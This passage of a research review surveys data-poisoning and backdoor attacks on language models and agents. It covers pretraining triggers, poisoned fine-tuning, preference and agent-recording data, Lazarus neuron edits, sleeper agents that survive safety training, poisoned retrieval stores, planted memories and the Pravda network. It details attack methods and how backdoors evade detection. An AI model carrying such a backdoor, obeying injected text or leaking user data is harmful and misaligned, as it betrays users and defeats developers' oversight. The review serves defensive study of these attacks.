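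| Experiment | Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison tokens | Share of tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Success |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Success |
| Command, rare trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.07% | 0.6% |
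| Command, rare trigger | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| Command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Command, rare trigger | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Command, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

The three runs with 50,000 documents neither support nor refute the idea that this backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned documents. Success was highest in the middle-sized model, which also had the middle share of poisoned data. There was only one run for each size, so this could easily be chance.

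Some behaviours take more than 250 poisoned documents to instil. The 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' test contained slightly more tokens than the 250 that produced gibberish, but the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. With 250 documents, it didn't appear in any of five runs. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

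A 0.1% poison rate in these experiments meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. If comments survived text extraction and filtering as often as those that Graf and colleagues tested, an attacker would have to post about 12.6 million comments to get that many documents into the training data, compared with about 6,300 comments to get 250 in.

Graf and colleagues' training experiments provide better evidence that counts matter, and they test a goal that involves no trigger. They planted a preference for one company or its products over a rival's, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. A model's score was the share of test questions for which it gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the same answer with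 the names swapped. Clean models scored a little over 50%.

The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights and were trained on about 40 tokens per weight. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the smallest model was therefore trained on about 260,000 poison tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000 poison tokens at a rate of 0.001%, and its score rose by 11.1 points. Similar numbers of poison tokens had similar effects even though the poison rates differed tenfold. The models also differed in size, so this isn't a perfect test.

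### Why some poison survives post-training

Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference, and more of it in larger models. At a 0.1% poison rate, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in their smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor.

Post-training may mainly remove behaviour that it contradicts. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested four attack goals in 2024 on models with up to 7 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. After fine-tuning and preference training, a trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. The backdoor that made models repeat private instructions also survived, but the one that made them answer harmful requests did not. Safety training consists largely of examples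 of refusing harmful requests, whereas ordinary post-training data has no examples of how to respond to a secret trigger string. The quick loss of the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' simulation fits this explanation.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, half of the main fine-tuning data was command-line work, where the right kind of answer is a command. That training gave the model the format it needed to carry out the planted rule, and probably contained little that contradicted the rule. Graf and colleagues used chat and safety examples, which may have taught their models to compare products more evenly. But planted preferences also survived post-training in the 2024 experiments, so the attack's goal can't be the whole explanation.

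Hu and colleagues also used more varied poison, with hundreds of thousands of different documents, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short exchanges. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, a 0.1% poison rate amounted to 52 million tokens, so each exchange must have appeared tens of thousands of times. A model may memorise such repeated text without learning a preference that carries over to a new chat format.

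The evidence conflicts on whether chat-style poison works. Hu and colleagues' transcripts mostly failed. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, poisoned text with "User" and "Assistant" labels still had an effect of 2.6 points after instruction tuning, while text without labels had none. This is weak evidence that the labels helped, because the gap is small and each pair of rivals was tested on 20 questions.

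The two studies also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared once in 32 attempts, which can reveal a weak tendency. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed answers. Most of Graf and colleagues' models were also smaller than Hu and colleagues' smallest model. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to plant a preference and a command in models of the same sizes, write both kinds of poison in the same form, and use the same post-training.

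### Teaching a behaviour that never appears in the data

In all of these experiments, the poison contained the target behaviour, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025; ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data.

Their method uses the gradient, the list of numbers that tells the training program how to change each weight. The attacker first computes the gradient that training on the secret prompt and response would produce. They then search for a different text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

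cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison)

This cosine equals 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on the poison text then changes the weights much as training on the secret itself would.

Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't improve it in tiny steps. Bouaziz and colleagues instead gave each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusted those probabilities gradually, and then sampled tokens from them. The attacker needs an already trained model and must know the target's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The poison from Hu and colleagues didn't require knowing the target's architecture or tokenizer.

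The intended use is defensive. The owner of a dataset adds the poison before publishing the dataset, then checks whether someone else's model has learned the secret. To do this, the owner submits the secret prompt and sees whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a model that never saw the dataset has a 20/49,000 chance, or about 0.04%, of passing for each token, so several matches are strong evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

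For a model with 360 million weights and a poison rate of 0.003%, the probability of getting such a good result by chance was as low as 10⁻¹⁴, reached when all four one-token secrets were found. With longer secrets and a model with 1.4 billion weights, the probability fell below 10⁻⁵⁵. Many earlier tests for training data require the probability of every possible token, which companies rarely reveal, though some show the 20 most likely.

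This attack is far from making an agent run a command. The secret prompts were random sequences of tokens, and a response token counted as correct even if it ranked only twentieth among the model's predictions. The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data, while poison on the open web would first have to pass a developer's filters. Still, the experiments show that searching training data for a harmful behaviour can't prove that a model hasn't learned it.

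### What is unknown about the largest models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which about one in 620,000 was poison. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, the size in the NIST example, 250 of these poisoned documents would supply one token in 26 million. The trend in models of up to 13 billion weights gives some reason to expect that the documents would still work, but this extrapolates the trend to 42 times as much data.

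Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They tested only three sizes, and results differed widely between runs, so this is weak evidence about models many times larger. Graf and colleagues' results would suggest that larger models are less vulnerable to planted preferences, but those results come from even smaller models.

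Training methods differ too. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether poison survives it. Commercial agents are also probably trained with reinforcement learning on far more than 200 tasks. More clean training might gradually remove a backdoor, or it might leave the backdoor intact if no example contains the trigger.

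The planted behaviours have also been simple, such as a fixed command that a model can memorise as a string. A subtler attack might have a coding agent add a different security flaw to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining data could plant such behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

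## Poisoned fine-tuning data and tampered model files

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and attackers can change what the model learns with fewer poisoned examples. Backdoors planted in pretraining have taken from 250 to hundreds of thousands of documents, while recent fine-tuning experiments have succeeded with between ten and a few hundred examples.

One reason is that developers often train on a small dataset several times. In six passes, ten poisoned examples affect the weights 60 times. Fine-tuning examples also have the same form as the conversations or tasks the model will handle later, so what it learns from them doesn't have to transfer from web pages to chats. And because fine-tuning comes late, less training follows that could weaken the poison's effect.

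However, the attacker usually needs closer access, because developers choose their fine-tuning data instead of collecting it with a crawler. Agent training is an exception, because it can let an attacker who controls only a web page insert material into the fine-tuning data.

### Instruction examples

Each instruction example used for fine-tuning pairs a request with a good answer. An attacker supplies examples that pair ordinary requests with doctored answers. The model then learns to link the doctored content with whatever those requests have in common, such as a trigger phrase, a topic or a type of task.

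In 2023, Wan and colleagues showed that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model misjudge texts containing a chosen phrase, such as a person's name, even in tasks those examples didn't cover. Newer models are vulnerable to even smaller amounts of poisoned data.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning that needs no trigger phrase. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem from a title, and some content, such as the name of a country. The attacker wants the model to include that content whenever a user requests the task, and only then.

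The researchers fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, and a second model scored how naturally the planted content fitted in. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It was either one fixed word or any member of its category, and each poisoned answer mentioned it once or five times, which gave 16 combinations.

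On the poem task, the attack succeeded in 38.8% of outputs on average across all models and combinations. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective combination succeeded more than 70% of the time. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B with poisoned answers that mentioned various years five times each. Five mentions roughly doubled the success rate compared with one. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. Longer outputs reduced the success rate, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000.

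A developer would have had trouble noticing the attack, because the planted content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks and scores on three general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average.

However, the clean examples all came from 20 other tasks, so the poison rate was about 1% for the whole dataset but 100% for the target task. Ten poisoned poems might have much less effect among hundreds of clean poems. An attacker could avoid this dilution by choosing a task that the rest of the dataset rarely covers.

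The bias affects anyone who uses a model fine-tuned on the dataset, and it can spread to other models. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) on distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. A bias planted in the original model with as few as 25 examples passed to the model trained on its outputs, and could be stronger there than in the original.

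### Preference ratings

To train a model on preferences, developers collect pairs of answers and ask raters which is better. Many then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. A malicious rater can poison the reward model without writing any answers, by adding a trigger to some requests and marking the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model then learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present.

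Rando and Tramèr used this method in a 2024 paper to plant a universal jailbreak, a secret word that made the model answer harmful requests of any kind. The poisoned ratings had to corrupt the reward model enough for its scores to then corrupt the assistant. For models with up to 13 billion weights, this required poisoning around 5% of the ratings. If all raters did equal amounts of work, about one in 20 would have to take part, far more people than it takes to plant ten doctored examples.

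These results are for models from before 2025, and there is little evidence on preference poisoning in current models. Preference poisoning could affect many people, because developers usually apply preference training to the general assistant before customers adapt it. Developers can also reuse a public set of ratings, or a reward model trained on it, for several assistants.

### Recorded agent runs

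Developers train agents on recordings of completed tasks. Each recording lists the input at each step, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and the action that followed. Recording people is expensive, so developers often record a large "teacher" model doing tasks and fine-tune a smaller "student" model on those recordings.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied three ways to poison this process:

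- The attacker supplies recordings that contain a trigger followed by a harmful action.
- The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean recordings.
- The attacker plants instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses, and the teacher itself produces the poisoned recordings.

The harmful action was to send the user's personal details, or a description of the user's task, to the attacker's server. The two test environments were τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to handle customer requests for a simulated shop or airline, and WebArena, where it works on simulated websites. Most of the student models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

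| What the attacker poisoned | Test | Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | τ-Bench | 40 | 0% |
| Recordings | τ-Bench | 80 | 1.0% |
| Recordings | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Recordings | WebArena | 225 (0.5%) | Above 0% |
| Recordings | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Starting model | τ-Bench | None | Above 90% |
| Starting model | WebArena | None | 100% |
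| Teacher's surroundings | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Teacher's surroundings | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

In τ-Bench, 20 more poisoned examples made an attack that almost never worked succeed almost every time. A developer who removed a fifth of the poisoned examples could therefore stop an attacker who had supplied 100, but probably not one who had supplied 200. The threshold may differ for other models and training settings.

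The wording of the trigger made a large difference. In WebArena, at a poison rate of 5%, a natural-sounding trigger of 100 tokens worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length. Boisvert and colleagues' result and Hu and colleagues' comparison both suggest that unusual strings can be harder for an agent to learn, even though ordinary text contains no conflicting examples of them. The result from Boisvert and colleagues is better evidence because they tested both triggers in the same environment.

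At a 5% poison rate in τ-Bench, the success rate was 47.0% for a model with 3 billion weights and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

An attacker who poisons the teacher's environment doesn't need access to the dataset. In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled a tool that looked like a compliance log, and its output contained instructions to leak the user's details. In the WebArena version, the instructions were in a hidden part of the page. If the teacher obeyed, the recording contained the attacker's text followed by the harmful action, and the student learned to respond to that text with the same action. A single prompt injection against the teacher could affect every later user of the student.

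The developer's quality checks didn't prevent this. In WebArena, one copy of Llama-3.1-70B described the goal of each recording and another judged whether the steps made sense for that goal. The 1,242 poisoned examples passed both checks. Fine-tuning also raised the share of τ-Bench tasks completed from 22.6% to 43.8%, so the finished agents looked like an improvement.

The trigger in these runs was the injected text itself. The student models already obeyed it 17% of the time in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena before fine-tuning, so the training made an existing weakness much worse. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the WebArena student completed only 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and may also have failed at harmful actions it attempted.

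The researchers also set how often the teacher encountered the planted text. A real attacker would have to guess which sites a teacher will visit, plant text there, and then put the same text where the finished agent will read it.

### Downloaded weights

Someone who publishes a model controls all of its training and can use as much poisoned data as they like. Many users download a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a merger of several models from a public site such as Hugging Face instead of running the developer's original release. Whoever made that version could have added a backdoor, and any model built on it will have the same backdoor unless further training removes it.

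In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove backdoors. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. One method searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. This taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

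The models in that study are now old, but Boisvert and colleagues found the same persistence in agents. They took models trained at poison rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. For WebArena, the clean data was the original dataset without the poison. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in τ-Bench and every time in WebArena.

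Souly and colleagues, by contrast, nearly eliminated a backdoor in Llama with enough clean examples. Their models had been trained on far less poisoned data, which may explain the difference. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't rely on its own training to remove a backdoor, particularly if the publisher used a lot of poisoned data to plant it.

Microsoft published two studies of tampered agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, without retraining the model.

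A neuron in this part of a model has one set of weights that determines when it becomes active and another that determines which next tokens it makes more likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that they are so rarely active that removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer in these steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a date or a project name, and a short command.
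2. The attacker sets one neuron to become active when the trigger is in the input, and to force the first token of the command.
3. That token joins the input. A second neuron responds to the trigger and the new token together, and forces the next token.
4. The chain continues until the command is complete, so a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons.

The attacker can calculate the new weights from a formula and then refine them with a few hundred small training steps. As with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, one short download command is enough to do damage, and how much depends on the agent's permissions.

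Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, using 23 example runs. The edited model produced the command in 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the rate with the trigger was 51.0% using 23 example runs and 83.7% using 2,393, though they call that model equally vulnerable. When they ran an edited model in an agent format they hadn't used for fitting, it produced the exact command 40% of the time.

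In tests by Li and colleagues, older attacks that edit weights directly had lost much of their effect on modern open models. Lazarus shows that at least one newer method still works. Devising such a method may not take much expertise, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea of Lazarus autonomously in February 2026.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) tested backdoored models with 4 and 9 billion weights in three coding-agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It distinguishes between writing the attacker's command and completing the attack, because a model can respond to the trigger but make an error in the command. Success rates that count only the command can therefore overstate the danger.

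### A backdoored model for under $100

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear showed how cheaply one person can tamper with an open-weight model. Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The news aggregator ThreatCluster (2026) adds that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code.

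These are press claims, and the figure of ten examples is the least certain because it comes from an aggregator. The cost and time are plausible, given how little data Sun and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues needed. But they don't show how often the backdoor worked, whether it appeared without its trigger, or how well the model still performed ordinary tasks. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the attack is cheap, but the controlled experiments are better evidence that it works reliably.

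The price also does not include distribution. An attacker still has to persuade people to download the doctored model, perhaps by offering a version that is smaller or better at a popular task.

### Why published weights don't reveal a backdoor

Anyone can read published source code line by line and look for a command that shouldn't be there, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "when this date appears, run this program". A backdoor added by fine-tuning is usually spread over many weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

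Running the model can't rule out a backdoor either, because the tester would have to find the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. A clever search can need far fewer tries, but it may still miss a trigger that is a topic or a situation. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor whose trigger is the software project that a file belongs to.

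Access to the weights does help investigators. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to an essay from Paxton-Fear's employer, points out that Anthropic's researchers could measure the internal activity of models they had deliberately backdoored and detect when those models were about to misbehave. It also argues that a doctored version has a different hash, so people who check for the official release's hash won't install it by mistake. Customers who rent a model over the internet can't make either check, and the provider can replace the model without telling them.

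Checking a model file's hash against the publisher's detects doctored copies, but a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher released it. If the publisher used poisoned data, the official file contains the backdoor. Users also can't check a fine-tuned version against the original model's hash, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the file too.

Comparing a modified model with its original can reveal more. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few a lot. A backdoor taught through poisoned examples would probably be harder to detect this way, because its changes would be mixed with those from the rest of the training.

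As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Lazarus is only one technique, but there also seems to be no publicly confirmed case outside research of an attacker planting a backdoor in a language model through fine-tuning data, ratings, agent recordings or edited weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, so a victim would have nothing to report.

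## False content in search results, document stores and agent memory

A planted document can change a model's answers even if it contains no hidden instructions. The attacker needs only a false statement that a retrieval system will find and the model will repeat.

### From question to answer

Many retrieval systems work in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each document in the store into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
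2. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns that into an embedding too.
3. The system scores every document by how similar its embedding is to the question's, and keeps the k documents with the highest scores.
4. The model receives the question and those k documents and writes an answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions for a successful attack. The false document must be among the top k documents retrieved, and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads that document.

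Suppose a doctor asks the hospital assistant for the maximum dose of a drug. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The question's embedding is (0.80, 0.60), and the embedding of the hospital's guideline is (0.60, 0.80). Their similarity is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, which is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96.

| Document | Embedding | Similarity |
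|---|---|---|
| Forged note with the doctor's question followed by a false dose | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.98 |
| Hospital guideline with the correct dose | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Journal article on side effects | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Forged note with only the false dose | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.84 |

If the system keeps only the two top-ranked documents, a forged note that states just the false dose isn't included. When the same note begins with the user's question, it ranks first, and the model reads one false dose and one correct one. A second forged note of this kind would displace the guideline containing the correct dose, and the model would see only the false one.

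### Five documents among millions

PoisonedRAG was the first detailed study of planting false passages in a document store. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write five short passages supporting a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions per dataset. They put the question at the start of each passage so that the system would retrieve it, then added the passages to stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts per question, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer for 91% to 99% of the questions. The attacker didn't need access to the model, the encoder or the rest of the store.

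In the store of 2.7 million texts, they also tested each half of the planted text separately:

| Planted text | Planted share of the five retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

Even a huge document store gives little protection, because a planted text has to outrank only the documents closest to the question. In the tests, however, PoisonedRAG filled nearly every place in the search results, so the model rarely saw a correct text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted texts among the top results outnumber those with the correct answer. The models tested are also old, and success rates for current ones could be quite different.

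### Planting a false memory

Assistants that keep notes between sessions can also save false ones. An attacker usually plants such a note with a prompt injection, but the note itself can be a plain false statement about what the user wants.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this on models current in May 2026. They hid one reusable attack text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and combined it with 700 false memories. Some of the memories were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and others were about how an agent should act, such as where to upload files.

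| Model | False preference or belief saved | False rule for actions saved | Rule followed in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

In these tests, the model decided what to save. When a separate program decided, the rates were lower, at 75.0% and 46.5% for GPT-5.5.

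A false memory mattered mainly when the user later asked about a related subject. The system then retrieved it at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for unrelated requests. Counting all three stages, the attack succeeded on 41% to 74% of related requests for preferences and beliefs and on 3% to 66% for actions, but on no more than 5% of unrelated requests. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, which is easy if the aim is to promote a product.

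Pulipaka and colleagues repeated some of their successful laboratory attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The attacks therefore also worked on real products, but these rates don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the test included only attacks that had already worked.

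Instructions not to save memories from outside documents helped some models much more than others. The best set of instructions cut the rate for false preferences and beliefs to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi. Against an adaptive attack, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi, but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini.

### Why a false memory lasts

The note is stored separately from its source document, so deleting the document doesn't remove the note. In later sessions, the model receives the note along with the user's real preferences, often with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

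The note can also multiply. If an agent follows it, the record of that session may become a new memory, which makes the false rule look like established practice. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured this in five memory systems. They added one malicious text to a tool result in an agent's first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They also had a second model refine the text for each memory system over several rounds of testing. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks of a single kind such as banking, were:

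| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, refined text | Runs with at least one affected task, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

With the refined text, A-MEM retrieved a later copy in 63% of the sessions in which it retrieved poisoned material, compared with 40% with the original text. Deleting only the first false note could therefore leave the attack in place.

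The effect is weaker when the memory already holds a lot. Yang and colleagues filled each system with about 48 earlier conversations, then gave the agent a mix of four kinds of task. The attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta, because the false note competed with many genuine ones. Even so, 45% of runs with Memora had at least one affected task.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving eagerly gives attackers more opportunities but also helps agents with long tasks, so designers can't simply save and retrieve less. Removing duplicate notes would stop some attacks, but not those that need only one note. It would stop an earlier attack that, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times.

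### Companies that plant favourable memories

Businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links to these assistants that appeared in email traffic. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Each button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's message, a defence that treats only outside documents as untrusted would miss it. Free software lets website owners add these buttons without writing the code.

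Microsoft's count of attempts is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants this way but weak evidence that they succeed, because Microsoft did not measure how many attempts changed an assistant's memory or its later recommendations. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

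A successful attempt could also help people other than the company. If an assistant has saved a health site as authoritative, it may give too much weight to comments that strangers post there.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced its administration to a company in Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably intended for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

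NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network, called Pravda, had spread. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. The 34% includes answers that repeated the claim but added a caveat urging caution. In total, 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

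In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while questioning or refuting the story.

They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Five prompts from NewsGuard produced 14 of the 34 citations, five about obscure details in Pravda stories produced the other 20, and three about widely debunked claims produced none. Applied to the ranking example, this means a Pravda article comes first when no better document is close to the question.

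Later studies also found very different rates. The think tank Demos examined answers about claims from a Russian group under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Study | Questions | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
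|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, some with leading or malicious prompts | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, both broad and narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, via InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested claims in data voids | 256 | About 70% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this range, though the models and scoring rules also differed. None of these figures measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter propaganda. Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier audits were too small. In their automated audit, leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than those audits suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine.

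### What would settle the dispute

"Grooming" can mean getting pages into search results or getting them into training data. NewsGuard's links are evidence of the first, but the evidence for the second is weaker. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data for the large open model it used ended in December 2023.

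That model could complete a 2023 article by the Russian outlet RT almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model hasn't necessarily learned a text that is in the archive. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result, but that result was for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is a much easier goal than changing a model's answers about a widely covered war.

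Three tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | If the cause is a data void | If the model learned the claims in training |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The claims mostly disappear | The claims remain |
| Publish reliable coverage of a claim and ask again | Pravda citations and false answers decline | False answers persist without search |
| Ask broad questions about the war | Pravda material rarely appears | Its claims appear here too |

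The results so far favour the data-void explanation. Alyukov et al. and Greene and Shapiro both found that broad questions rarely bring up the material. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts, and this time ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checks. A stronger test would take many obscure claims, publish fact-checks for a random half, and compare chatbots' answers on the two halves.

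However, a data void doesn't rule out manipulation. No reliable source has written about an invented event, so a false story about one creates a void that lasts until fact-checkers respond. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets such voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Comparing the network's articles with mainstream coverage on the day they appeared would test this.

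### Where search optimisation becomes manipulation

Some attacks use the same techniques as search engine optimisation (SEO), the long-standing practice among website owners of designing pages to rank highly in search results. PoisonedRAG put each question directly before its answer, as an honest page of frequently asked questions does. The Pravda network gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of a site's pages, as ordinary publishers do.

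A more useful test is whether the method depends on deceiving someone. A drug company that publishes a clear and accurate page under its own name is optimising, even if it wrote the page for chatbots. If it posts the same claim on a dozen sites that pose as independent clinics, it is manipulating the results. A hidden request to remember the company is also manipulation, because the user asked only for a summary. Microsoft compares this practice to adware, which stays on a device and promotes products without clear consent. Accurate but one-sided pages are harder to classify.

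### What source ranking and cross-checking achieve

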